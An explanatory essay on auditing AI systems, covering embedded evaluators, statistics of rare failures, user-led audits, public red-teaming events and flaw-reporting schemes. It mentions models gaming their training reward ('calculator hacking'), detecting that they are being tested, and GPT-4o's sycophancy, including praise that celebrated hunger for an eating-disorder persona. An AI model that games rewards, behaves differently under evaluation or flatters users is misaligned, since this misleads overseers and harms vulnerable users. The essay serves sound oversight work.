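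They would also bar lead auditors from owning shares in the company they examine, require a waiting period before people move between the auditor and the company, and separate auditing from consulting. Other industries often treat a client as a threat to independence once it supplies 10 or 15 per cent of an audit firm's fees. That limit may be too low for frontier AI, since there are so few companies to audit. Experts on these systems are also scarce, and many have worked at the companies and still own shares, which makes the other rules harder to follow.

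METR avoids the most obvious conflict of interest because, by its own account, it is funded mostly by donations, has never taken money from AI companies and can't accept gifts from employees of frontier developers. But it does use a significant amount of free access to the companies' models, which would be expensive to buy.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would normally have a conflict of interest. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could take away any authority METR has.

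The point about authority is the most serious. Anthropic's chief executive has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but a bank can't remove its supervisors. The social ties are also a problem, although METR's record is some evidence that they haven't made it lenient. In a review published in May, METR (2026) found that a section of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that METR considered weak evidence, and had counted one missing answer as a "no".

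Anthropic selects its own evaluators. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company names METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and states that evaluators should have relevant expertise and own no Anthropic equity. These requirements are sensible, but the company decides who meets them. A regulator or an industry body could instead assign auditors from an approved list, so that an auditor wouldn't lose its next job over a harsh report. Illinois already requires large developers to have independent audits, so they at least can't respond to a harsh auditor by forgoing audits.

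### Who may publish, and what follows a bad result

Anthropic's terms for METR improved during October. For the misalignment review, Anthropic could have blocked publication entirely. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that six METR staff now have almost the same access to internal tools and systems as Anthropic's risk team, and that Anthropic cannot veto publication of METR's risk analysis.

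Anthropic could still redact non-public information from the November assessment, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing information. These disclosures are a good minimum for any such agreement, because without them readers can't tell whether a report is missing important information.

A company can also withdraw from a study before anything is published. In METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, participants could do so without any public announcement. That probably made it easier to recruit them, but readers of such a study see only the companies that stayed. METR also acknowledged that its working relationships with the companies affected redactions and how it handled unflattering claims.

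An unfavourable finding has no automatic consequence. METR criticized the February report and expected Anthropic to revise the public version. It published its original review next to an updated one so that readers could see its first verdict. METR still agreed with the report that the risk was very low, because of other evidence such as its own tests, so Anthropic had little reason to resist. Nobody has yet seen what happens when an embedded evaluator concludes that a model is too dangerous to use and the company disagrees.

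Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) criticizes the same problem in government testing, where British and American institutes test models before release but the company has no obligation to listen to them. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, a regulator. They also suggest that auditors draw a negative conclusion if a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors can.

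The most helpful change would be a modest rule that lets evaluators who find a serious danger report it to a regulator, with the evidence, whatever their contract allows them to publish. The company could still keep its secrets from competitors, but it could no longer use the contract to hide the danger from the regulator. The rule helps only if the evaluator finds the danger, and even an expert with months of access can test only a small part of what millions of users will try.

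## How users find faults that experts miss

Experts miss some faults because they can't run enough tests. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 independent tests of a chatbot and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of passing all *n* tests is (1 − *p*)^*n*. That chance drops to 5 per cent when *p* is about 3/*n*, a result known as the rule of three. The developer can be 95 per cent confident that the chatbot fails in no more than 3 conversations out of 10,000. With 100 million conversations a day, that still allows up to 30,000 failures daily.

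| Tests without a failure | Highest failure rate they leave open | Failures a day in 100 million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 300,000 |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 million | 3 in 1 million | 300 |
| 100 million | 3 in 100 million | 3 |

The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but most test sets belong near the top of the table. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) notes that test sets usually contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models handle billions a day.

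### When tests don't resemble real use

The calculation also assumes that the tests are a random sample of what users do. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenAI researchers, gives three reasons why this is often false. Tests cover too few uses, developers choose many prompts because they are difficult, and models can often detect that they are being tested. Difficult prompts can make a model look worse than it is in ordinary use, while narrow coverage can make it look better, so a developer can't correct the estimate by adding a standard safety margin.

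The OpenAI researchers instead replayed real conversations with an older model, keeping everything up to a user's message and having the new model write the next reply. They counted how often the new replies contained misbehaviour and compared this with the model's behaviour after release. Across the whole study, they analysed about 1.3 million conversations.

When the rate of a problem changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replaying predicted the direction of the change 92 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. But for GPT-5.4, it did no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same. It also badly underestimated "calculator hacking", a way the model games its training reward. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real figure was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences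 between the simulation and the real product, which engineers may be able to reduce.

Even a perfect simulation would miss very rare faults. A fault that affects one reply in 10 million has only about a 10 per cent chance of appearing in a million replayed conversations, but it would occur about ten times a day in a product that gives 100 million replies a day. Only the product's users are numerous enough to run into it regularly, and they still have to notice it and report it.

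### How everyday audits work

Users sometimes investigate a fault together without anyone organising them. *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021) examined 15 such cases and described a common pattern. Someone notices something odd during normal use and tells others, who suggest explanations and test them. In the audits that get furthest, the company then fixes the problem.

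The best-known case began in September 2020, when a Twitter user posted a screenshot of a video call to show that Zoom's software had trouble recognising a colleague with darker skin. Twitter automatically cropped large pictures to the part its algorithm scored as most interesting, and the preview showed only the user, who had lighter skin. The user swapped the two sides of the picture and reposted it, with the same result.

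Thousands of people joined in. One put the American politicians Mitch McConnell and Barack Obama at opposite ends of a long picture, and the preview showed McConnell whichever end he was on. Somebody suggested that the algorithm might be selecting McConnell's red tie over Obama's blue one, but swapping the ties didn't change the result. Others tried different backgrounds and levels of contrast, or used pictures of cartoon characters and dogs.

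Twitter had said it tested the cropping algorithm for bias before using it. After the audit, the company promised to rely less on machine learning for cropping and give users more control.

The tie experiment was a good test because it changed only one thing. But a few photographs can't show how often the algorithm favoured lighter skin, and people are more likely to share a striking result than a dull one. The fault users had found was worth measuring, but that still required a large, balanced set of pictures.

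Users also know things that testers don't. Shen and colleagues describe a team that spent months removing racial and gender bias from software that captions pictures. After release, the team learned from users that the software labelled mosques and synagogues as "churches". In another case, a computer engineer noticed that Google Translate translated the Persian word for "condolences" as "congratulations" when the message was addressed to people of certain countries, such as Lebanon. A tester who couldn't read Persian would have seen a normal English sentence.

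### Which complaints get attention

The attention a complaint attracts is a poor guide to whether it is true or serious. In January 2019, more than a year before the race audit, a Twitter user noticed the same cropping algorithm cutting off two women's heads and focusing on their chests, while keeping two men's heads in the picture. Hardly anyone joined in, and Twitter changed nothing in response. Shen and colleagues consider several explanations for the difference in attention, including the prominence of the Black Lives Matter movement in 2020, but don't settle on one.

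In two audits of review sites by their users, the unproven fault got more publicity than the one users could demonstrate. Small businesses suspected that Yelp hid their good reviews if they refused to buy advertising, and they compared experiences on Yelp's forums. The dispute led to wide publicity and almost 700 lawsuits, but nobody proved the bias and the lawsuits failed. On Booking.com, guests who gave a hotel the lowest possible mark in every category found that the site turned this into a score of 2.5 out of 10. That fault was easy to demonstrate but got little publicity, perhaps because less money was at stake for the guests and they had no way to talk to one another on the site. Booking.com later lowered the minimum score to 1.

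A company that responds only to complaints that spread will miss real faults and spend time on false ones. It also needs a way to test complaints that don't spread.

### Extending one person's judgement

A user who finds three bad examples can't easily show that they belong to a pattern. Lam, Gordon and colleagues (2022), in *End-User Audits*, built a tool called IndieLabel to help with this. They tested it on Perspective API, software that publishers such as The New York Times use to score how "toxic" a comment is. An audit takes about half an hour:

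1. **The user rates about 20 comments** on a five-point scale from "not at all toxic" to "extremely toxic". The set includes extra borderline comments, where people's views are most informative.
2. **Software predicts how the same user would rate the rest of the dataset.** It does this by comparing the user's ratings with those of the many people whose judgements trained the system, much as a shop recommends products from the choices of similar customers. This takes about 30 seconds.
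3. **The user picks a topic** and sees where Perspective API disagrees with the predicted ratings.
4. **The user checks individual comments**, selects examples and writes a report for the developer.

Seventeen people without technical training tested Perspective API and found problems that expert audits had already identified, as well as some that experts had underreported. The API missed veiled hate and wrongly flagged slurs that the targeted groups now use for themselves. Experts can test for these problems only if they think of them first.

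The predicted ratings are guesses, so users need to check the examples before reporting a pattern. The method also requires a dataset that records how individual people rated each item, which many developers don't publish. Users may also disagree with the software when it isn't at fault. Stanford HAI's *A DIY Approach to Algorithmic Audits* (2022) reports that participants disagreed about a slur for people with intellectual disabilities. Some objected only when a comment used it to insult someone, while others wanted it removed everywhere. No test can settle which rule is right, but the developer has to choose one, and the audit shows whom each rule would upset.

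### Public testing events

Organisers can also gather many people and ask them to make a system fail, which is known as red teaming. *Red Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks* (Mislove, 2023) describes an event at the DEF CON hacker convention in Las Vegas in August 2023 as the first public one of this kind. Leading AI companies supplied the models. According to the organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, 2,244 people held 17,469 conversations with eight models in two and a half days. Participants chose from 21 tasks and submitted a conversation when they thought they had succeeded. Graders accepted 2,702 of the 6,384 submissions, or about 42 per cent.

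The table combines the organisers' count of conversations with the success rates in ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses*.

| What participants tried to get from the chatbot | Conversations | Submissions judged successful |
|---|---|---|
| A mistake in mathematics | 1,668 | 76% |
| A made-up place | 1,069 | 61% |
| False information about the law | 435 | 45% |
| Unequal treatment caused by overcorrecting for bias | 191 | 40% |
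| A claim that some group of people is worth less | 773 | 24% |
| An excuse for human rights abuses | 529 | 20% |

Participants were trying to cause failures and submitted only their best attempts, so these percentages don't show how often the models fail in ordinary use. They also don't describe any one company's product. OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) notes that the data didn't identify the companies, and that some had supplied research models with little safety training. All the models are now old.

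The more lasting finding is that well-known hacking tricks mostly didn't work on the chatbots, but ordinary questions containing a false assumption often produced errors. One participant asked how the world economy was affected by Qatar being the biggest producer of iron. Qatar isn't a significant producer, but the chatbot went along with the claim and described the country as having large ore reserves. Someone who believed the claim could have asked the same question and come away more convinced. Testers who concentrate on deliberate attacks could overlook this fault, although it probably affects far more people.

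Volunteers also choose the tasks they prefer, so coverage is uneven. The most popular task, getting a chatbot to reveal a hidden credit card number, attracted 2,350 conversations. Getting one to give false information about citizens' rights, which could affect how someone votes or files taxes, attracted 275. An organiser who wants even coverage has to assign some tasks or offer more points for the less popular ones.

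Later events recruited more widely. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot with the US standards agency NIST that was open to any adult living in the United States. Its 457 participants tried to get harmful food advice from a meal planner, mistakes from a travel assistant, and spoilers from a film and television guide. Kennedy and colleagues argue that other countries could copy the approach, but give few results showing how many new faults it finds. In late 2024, Singapore's government organised an event where more than 350 people from nine countries tested four models for stereotypes in English and regional languages (Singapore AISI, *IMDA's AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge*, 2025). Testing for stereotypes in regional languages is probably the best use of such events, since a team in California can't easily judge whether a joke in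 another language is insulting.

### When AI helps the auditors

Most people have never tried to test an AI system and don't know where to start. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) gave 71 students 12 minutes to find failures in a shopping chatbot on their own and another 12 minutes with AI help. About half did the assisted round first. The AI suggested messages to send, pointed out possible failures in the replies, and drafted a report that the student could edit.

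The average share of messages that provoked a failure rose from 4.0 per cent without the tool to 14.2 per cent with it. Thirty students did better with the tool and six did worse. The other 35, nearly half, found no failures with or without it.

The students themselves decided whether a reply counted as a failure, and the AI advised them in only one of the two rounds. Some of the increase may therefore come from the AI persuading them that acceptable replies were bad. They also rated 43 per cent of their tests as high or critical severity with the AI's help, and 14 per cent without it. To separate better testing from persuasion, independent experts would have to judge the same replies without knowing which round they came from.

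There are other signs that students relied heavily on the AI. It flagged 275 of the 310 messages in the assisted round, and students recorded the same type of failure as the AI in 264 of those 275 cases. Yet they counted only 51 of the 310 as successful, so at least 224 of the AI's flags were on tests that the students didn't consider successful. This suggests that many copied its label without much thought. They also submitted 150 of 160 AI-written reports unchanged. One student admitted that with AI help they "didn't spend much time actually thinking about it".

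An AI that tells all users what to look for and what they found could make their results more alike. That would weaken the main reason for involving users, if the value of a user audit comes from their different experiences. The study gives some evidence on the effect of telling users what to look for. With the AI's suggestions, students tried 3.3 kinds of test on average, up from 2.5, although 33 of the 71 tried no more kinds than they did without them. The group as a whole covered the same range in both rounds. Some students said the suggestions gave them ideas, and six said they began to write in the same style as the AI.

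A better design might let users test and judge a reply before they see the AI's opinion. The AI could then point out anything they missed, and developers could see where the user and the AI disagreed. Park and colleagues didn't test this order.

### Chatbots that adapt to one person

Many chatbots now remember past conversations and change their answers to suit the user. Cha (2026) argues in *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing* that harm can therefore arise over one person's many conversations, where a tester with a new account would never see it. Suppose a chatbot learns a user's ethnic background and keeps suggesting food from that culture. The user may like this at first but later feel stereotyped. Each suggestion looks harmless on its own, and another user of the same background might be happy with all of them.

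Cha thinks audits usually make three assumptions that are false here: that testers can define a harm without watching real use, that members of a group experience the harm in the same way, and that the harm stays the same over time. The paper doesn't measure how often current audits miss such harms. It also leaves aside slurs and open abuse, which nearly everyone would recognise from a single reply.

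The argument is a convincing criticism of tests that start from an empty account, but outsiders may still be able to reproduce some of these harms. If a user shared the whole conversation and whatever the chatbot had stored about them, a researcher could change one detail and see whether the answer changed. *MonitrLLM* (2026) describes a tool that communities use to collect their members' real conversations, along with what each person wanted and how they thought it went. The main obstacle is privacy, because the history that explains the harm may also reveal someone's health problems or family quarrels.

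Alternatively, the chatbot could learn what upsets each user and avoid it. Cha objects that this puts most of the work on the people whom the standard settings suit least. They have to correct the chatbot more often and may have to reveal more about themselves in the process. Cha would instead let users mark a harmful moment during a conversation and, if they want, adopt or change descriptions written by others. This would save users some work, but the company would still decide whether to act on their feedback.

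### What users can't be expected to find

People who take part in user audits are rarely typical users. DEF CON attracted people willing to queue at a hacker convention, and Park's students were all taking the same university course. One good example from such a group is enough to show that a fault exists, but the group can give a misleading estimate of how common the fault is or whom it affects most. Someone who uses a chatbot to fill in a benefits form, and has no time for audits, may run into faults that no volunteer does.

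Finding faults is also work, and companies benefit from it. *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (2022) reports that staff at AI companies have trouble recruiting and motivating users to take part in audits. Twitter tried a "bias bounty" for its cropping algorithm in 2021. DEF CON's three winners each got a graphics card worth $4,500. But most participants in such contests get nothing. Paying for each confirmed fault would be fairer, but could encourage people to report many trivial ones.

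Some of this work is distressing. Park and colleagues point out that auditors may have to read harmful material and sometimes invent harmful situations. Organisers should at least let auditors choose which subjects to test and let them stop at any time. Ordinary users who come across such material get no warning.

Users also miss faults when a system seems competent. Rezk (2026) ran workshops in which people audited a search system. When its results were more convincing, participants trusted it more, examined it less, and failed to notice manipulations. They asked to see the documents it searched and how it ranked them. Similarly, most people in the experiments on chatbot explanations accepted wrong answers that sounded reasonable.

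Other faults don't show up in any one user's experience. The refused loan applicant sees one decision and can't tell whether the model treats a whole neighbourhood unfairly. In a case that Shen and colleagues include, a technology entrepreneur found that his Apple Card had a credit limit 20 times higher than his wife's, although she had the better credit score and they filed joint tax returns. He noticed only because they could compare their limits, and one couple's figures can't show how the card treated women in general. Strangers who apply to the same bank don't normally compare results, so someone has to collect many cases to find a pattern.

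## How users and experts turn reports into verified findings

A complaint about an AI system becomes a verified finding when someone else can reproduce the fault and show what causes it. Users can rarely do both alone because they can't see how the system works, and experts need users to tell them where to look. The company usually holds the rest of the evidence, such as its logs and the exact version of the model.

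### One complaint from start to finish

Suppose a pharmacy runs a chatbot on another company's model. A father asks it in Polish how much fever medicine to give a four-year-old, and it gives him the adult dose. The table follows his complaint through nine steps. "The company" means the pharmacy or the developer, whichever has the information.

| Step | The user supplies | The expert supplies | The company must disclose | How it fails |
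|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Knowledge of Polish and a look at the bottle | Advice on which answers to check | Which languages it has tested | The answer sounds right, so he doesn't check it |
| Record | The whole conversation | A list of the details needed | The model version and settings | He saves only a picture of the last answer |
| Report | What happened and who could get hurt | A form with plain questions | Who handles complaints | The pharmacy and the developer send him to each other |
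| Sort | Answers to follow-up questions | A judgement of how serious it is | Its reasons for rejecting reports | The filter can't read Polish |
| Reproduce | Permission to reuse the conversation | Repeated tests | Access to the same version | The company has already changed the model |
| Find the cause | Similar cases from other people | Tests that change one thing at a time | The system prompt and reference documents | The expert can test the model but not the pharmacy's version of it |
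| Fix | A check that the new answer makes sense | Tests of related questions | What it changed | The company corrects one answer and leaves the cause |
| Tell the reporter | Word on whether the fault has gone | A plain explanation | The outcome and the reasons | He hears nothing and stops reporting faults |
| Publish | Consent to use the case | A summary without personal details | The fault, its dates and how many people it affected | The company announces the fix but not the harm |

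A screenshot of the last answer is a poor record because the answer may depend on earlier messages, the system prompt or what the chatbot remembers about the user. The father can't see all of this, but a report button could attach it automatically, with a code in place of the system prompt if the pharmacy wants to keep the text private.

The expert also has to repeat the test many times, because a chatbot can answer the same question differently each time. If the wrong dose appears in one answer out of 20, a single attempt will miss it 95 per cent of the time, so an expert who tests only once will probably reject a valid report. By the rule of three, the expert needs about 60 attempts to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing the error at least once.

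To find the cause, the expert asks the same question in English and gets the child's dose. The expert then asks again in Polish, this time without the pharmacy's reference documents, and gets the right answer. These tests lead the expert to a dosing sheet whose English abbreviations the model misreads when it answers in Polish. The developer could have missed this even after weeks of testing its own model.

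The pharmacy rewrites the sheet and tests the chatbot on other medicines and in other languages. It should also search its logs for other parents who were told the adult dose, since correcting the chatbot doesn't help anyone who has already followed its advice.

### Sorting 10,000 reports

The father's report may arrive with thousands of others, many of them mistaken or too vague to use. Suppose a company receives 10,000 reports, of which 200 are valid. Its filter catches 90 per cent of the valid reports and wrongly passes 5 per cent of the rest. The experts receive 180 valid reports and 490 invalid ones, so only 27 per cent are valid. The filter sorts about 95 per cent of reports correctly, but the company receives 49 invalid reports for every valid one, so even a small error rate lets many through.

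If a report includes a reproducible record, software can rerun the conversation before a person reads the report. Suppose that, as a result, 1 per cent of invalid reports pass instead of 5 per cent, and an expert spends 10 minutes on each report instead of 30.

| | Without a reproducible record | With one |
|---|---|---|
| Valid reports that reach experts | 180 | 180 |
| Invalid reports that reach experts | 490 | 98 |
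| Share that is valid | 27% | 65% |
| Experts' time | 335 hours | 46 hours |

The rates and times are invented, but they show why a better form can save more work than hiring a few more experts. In both cases, the filter still rejects 20 valid reports. Reading a random sample of the rejected reports is a slow way to recover them. Without reproducible records, an expert would have to read about 470 rejected reports to find one valid report.

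The filter is less likely to miss a fault if several people report it. If the filter has a 10 per cent chance of rejecting each valid report, and its mistakes are independent, it will reject all three reports of one fault only once in 1,000 cases. But a filter that can't process Polish would reject all three if they were written in Polish. The company should therefore measure how often its filter rejects valid reports in each language.

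### What makes a report usable

People without technical training can supply much of what experts need if the form asks for it clearly. Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *WeAudit*, first interviewed seven people who work on generative AI at companies and watched 11 users test an image generator. The users often sensed that a picture was harmful but struggled to explain why. The researchers then built a website that guides users through six activities:

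1. **Explore:** try different prompts, with examples of known faults for inspiration.
2. **Inspect:** compare the pictures from two prompts side by side.
3. **Reflect:** consider whether the pictures could harm the user or people they know.
4. **Report:** describe the problem on a structured form.
5. **Discuss:** comment on other people's reports in a forum.
6. **Verify:** check whether someone else's report is clear and explains the harm.

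Forty-five students at an American university used the site to test the image generator Stable Diffusion. They worked alone for 40 minutes, discussed the experience as a group, and could use the forum for the next three weeks. They submitted 164 reports, 74 per cent of which compared the results of different prompts. One student from Pakistan saw nothing wrong with the pictures for "Pakistani people" until seeing that the pictures for "Indian people" were much better in quality.

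Deng and colleagues showed the reports to 10 people who evaluate generative AI at companies. They found the reports useful largely because the form asked separately what the user saw, why it might be harmful, and to whom. The form also asked what the pictures would look like without the problem. The answer helped show what the user objected to, even if companies might not adopt the user's solution. Users could also tick a box if the problem was relevant to their own identity, which one practitioner thought would make a report more credible without requiring more personal data.

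The form still produced dozens of unclear reports. Deng and colleagues suspect this was partly because the form didn't ask how someone might use the pictures. A stereotyped picture of a professor may matter more in a school textbook than in a private message. Some practitioners also wanted users to rate how serious each problem was.

The researchers recruited 84 other people online to verify the reports. On average, about 80 per cent of them understood why the reporter found the pictures harmful. In a few cases, most verifiers didn't understand the harm but the whole research team did, perhaps because the reporter belonged to a group that few verifiers belonged to. A majority vote could therefore discard the reports that experts are least likely to produce themselves. Discussion can help because people give reasons, but 121 of the 164 reports received no comments.

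Students who looked at more examples tended to report more faults per prompt, but they often submitted close variations on those examples. About 69 per cent of the labels for affected groups concerned race or gender.

The practitioners judged reports about a product they didn't work on, and the study didn't follow any fault through to a fix. WeAudit is therefore good evidence about how to collect and sort reports, but not about whether companies will act on them.

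### The GPT-4o update that users liked at first

A company can have useful warnings and still give them too little weight. OpenAI did this with its flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The standard tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers thought the model felt "slightly off", mostly because of its tone and style. OpenAI launched the update because users had reacted positively, and later called the decision "the wrong call".

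The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon complained that the chatbot praised them excessively. In one of the more worrying examples, described in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for encouragement, and ChatGPT wrote lines that celebrated hunger. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

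By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early use, including users' feedback, that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt late that night to reduce the harm, and on Monday began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. The prompt change was sensible because it protected people while engineers prepared the slower fix.

OpenAI's early explanation was that several changes had each looked beneficial alone but combined badly. One used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward in training. The company believes the changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

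User feedback therefore probably helped cause the fault and later helped expose it. A thumbs-up shows that someone liked an answer, but people may like answers that are bad for them. An expert can test a written complaint that has the conversation attached. The testers could also have turned their unease into a test, for example by showing the model the same poor business plan twice, once as the user's own and once as a stranger's, and comparing the praise.

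OpenAI promised to let behaviour problems block future launches even when metrics looked good, to invite some users to test models earlier, and to explain known limitations when it announces smaller updates. Willison (2025) called its first statement "relatively thin", but compared the second to a good report on a service outage. The second statement is useful, but OpenAI didn't publish the testers' notes or the test results with it, so outsiders can't judge how clear the warning was.

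### Drivers who obtained their own data

Users and experts can sometimes investigate without the company's help. In Britain and the European Union, people have a legal right to copies of the personal data a company holds about them. Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit, used this right to request Uber drivers' data on their behalf. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) analysed the records of 258 British drivers, covering more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024.

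Uber used to keep a fixed share of each fare, most recently 25 per cent. In early 2023 it introduced dynamic pricing in London, which sets the passenger's fare and the driver's pay separately for each trip. Drivers could no longer see the fare, and Uber barred them from asking passengers about it. One driver told researchers about a passenger who had paid £64 for a trip that earned the driver £32. This account covered only one trip, so it could not show how often this happened.

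The drivers helped the researchers decide what to measure. Uber counts working time from when a driver accepts a trip, while an employment tribunal also counted the time drivers spend waiting for one. At a session with 15 drivers, some called the graph line that included waiting time "the real line". Between 2020 and 2024, average pay before costs such as fuel and insurance was £29.46 an hour by Uber's definition and £15.98 by the tribunal's.

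The researchers did the technical work. Each driver's data came in 40 to 45 files, and nothing in them directly linked a fare to the payment for the same trip, so the researchers matched the two by time. They couldn't calculate Uber's share for the year before dynamic pricing, because in February 2022 the files stopped showing what passengers paid.

After the change, Uber's average share was still 25 per cent, as the company had claimed. But the median rose to 29 per cent, and Uber took more than half of the fare on some trips. It also tended to take a larger share of expensive fares. The division of the money can therefore change a lot while the average share stays the same. If Uber takes 10 per cent of a £10 fare, 15 per cent of a £20 fare and 50 per cent of a £60 fare, its average share is 25 per cent, but it keeps £34 of the £90, or 38 per cent.

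Of the 114 drivers with records for the year before and the year after the change, 93 earned less per hour afterwards and 21 earned more. Their average hourly earnings fell from £18.52 to £17.07. This doesn't prove that dynamic pricing lowered their pay, because the number of drivers and the demand for trips may have changed as well. Drivers who shared their data may also have been unhappier with Uber than most. The evidence on Uber's share is stronger, because a share that varies from trip to trip is a direct result of the new system.

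Uber responded that it did "not recognise the figures", according to TaxiPoint's *Uber rejects University of Oxford study* (2025). It pointed out that its British drivers had earned more than £1 billion in three months, up on the year before. But total earnings can rise while hourly pay falls, if more people drive or drivers work longer. Binns and colleagues published their code and data, so others can check the analysis. Uber could answer it properly with figures for all its drivers.

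The study has been influential. The TUC, Britain's federation of trade unions, calls it the most comprehensive British evidence on dynamic pay. In September 2026 a related organisation, Worker Info Exchange International, filed a collective action in Amsterdam for drivers in seven countries. *Uber faces collective action over dynamic pay* (Richardson, 2026) reports the organisation's claim that British drivers have lost an average of £5,300 a year since 2021. *Uber drivers launch European class action over ‘soulless’ and ‘scary’ AI algorithm* (Booth, 2026) reports that the lawsuit also alleges that Uber's pay-setting system breaks privacy law. The court still has to test these claims.

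This approach is slow and needs an organisation with legal support. Binns and colleagues spent two years on the project and often needed complaints to regulators and help from lawyers to get the data. Courts can add some pressure. In 2023 an Amsterdam court found that Uber couldn't cite trade secrets to withhold information relevant to explaining its algorithmic decisions, and later ordered it to pay €584,000 for failing to comply, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023).

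Refused loan applicants could pool their data in the same way. The German project OpenSCHUFA has tried this with credit scores. Refused applicants would still need data on approved applicants to compare with their own.

### Protecting people who report flaws

The drivers had a legal right to their data, but people who test a chatbot may be breaking its terms of service. In 2024 the Federation of American Scientists warned that leading companies' terms prohibited research on safety and trustworthiness, so researchers risked losing their accounts or being sued. That March, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for a "safe harbor", a promise not to punish people who test AI systems in good faith. Companies had promised at the White House in 2023 to encourage outsiders to find and report problems, but Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* describes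 their progress more than a year later as uneven.

Shayne Longpre and colleagues propose a fuller system in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025). Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025) summarizes its three proposals. One is a standard flaw report with the details others need to reproduce a problem and judge its importance. Another is to protect testers from both lawsuits and account bans, because a company that promises not to sue could still stop their work by closing their accounts.

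The third proposal is a centre that shares reports among companies and tracks how they respond. A flaw in one system often appears in others built with similar data or methods. If the pharmacy reported its dosing problem to such a centre, other pharmacies could check their own documents. Longpre says that people currently either email a developer and may hear nothing more, or complain on social media. The centre would need good security because a list of unfixed flaws would help attackers.

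In January, HackerOne, which connects companies with outside security testers, launched a standard legal safe harbor for AI research (HackerOne, 2026). According to CyberScoop, companies that adopt it promise not to take legal action and to support researchers if someone else sues them over authorized research. This is an improvement, but adoption is voluntary, and the word "authorized" leaves companies some control over what outsiders may test. Many software companies' policies on reporting security flaws don't mention AI. Those that do tend to focus on technical weaknesses, although most AI incidents involve harmful content.

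*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* supported safe harbors for outside evaluators and protection for whistleblowers. SB 53 protects some employees who report dangers, but it doesn't give outside testers a safe harbor, so a volunteer in California who finds a serious flaw still depends largely on the company's goodwill.

### Letting the public decide how much explanation it wants

Testing can show that a system has a fault, but it can't settle how much accuracy people should give up for a system that can explain itself. Citizens' juries are one way to ask the public that question. Organisers choose a group that reflects the wider population, let its members hear and question experts, and ask them to reach a judgement.

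For *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (2021), Sabine van der Veer and colleagues ran two five-day juries in Britain with 18 people each. The jurors chose between three systems with different levels of accuracy and explanation. They preferred accuracy for diagnosing strokes and matching kidney donors with patients, but considered explanations at least as important in recruitment and criminal justice. Jurors thought explanations would help people improve their chances next time and help others find bias.

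This suggests that a refused job applicant has a stronger claim to an explanation than the general demand for "explainable AI" would imply, and that a stroke patient may care more about a correct diagnosis than an explanation. But 36 people can't represent the whole country, and the organisers told them how accurate each system was, which real patients and applicants seldom know. A simpler system also isn't always less accurate. Jurors depend on the experts they hear, so the organisers should publish the evidence and include experts who disagree.

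More recent panels have considered broader questions. In 2024, Belgium brought together 60 randomly selected citizens for three weekends to discuss the EU's approach to AI. A panel like this can set priorities, but its recommendations are harder to apply than a choice between three systems.

### Token participation and real influence

Companies can invite users to take part without giving them any influence. Deng and colleagues warn that tools like WeAudit leave the decision to act with the company. Several practitioners in their study said they would prioritize reports that surprised other users. One said such a problem might attract media attention if someone posted it on Twitter. Prioritizing reports this way may get some serious faults fixed quickly, but a fault that harms a small group without surprising anyone else could go unfixed for a long time.

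Payment is another sign of how seriously a company takes its users. The students in the WeAudit study tried an average of five sets of prompts for each report they submitted, and some who submitted few reports wrote especially valuable ones. Paying only per report would leave much of this work unpaid. But one practitioner pointed out that if companies paid for time, some people would pretend to be testing.

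Users can have real influence without a veto. They can help choose what to measure, as the Uber drivers did, and the company can commit to answering each serious report by a deadline and giving reasons if it decides not to act. An outside expert could review disputed cases. A company can still reasonably object to letting users decide everything, since they may disagree with one another, and the users who tried the GPT-4o update early liked a model that OpenAI soon had to withdraw.

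Users also need a way to act when the company won't cooperate. Deng and colleagues point to Turkopticon, a site where people who do small online jobs review the clients who hire them. The clients don't run the site, so they can't remove bad reviews. The Uber drivers were similarly independent because they had their own copies of the data, but they still couldn't make Uber change how it pays them.

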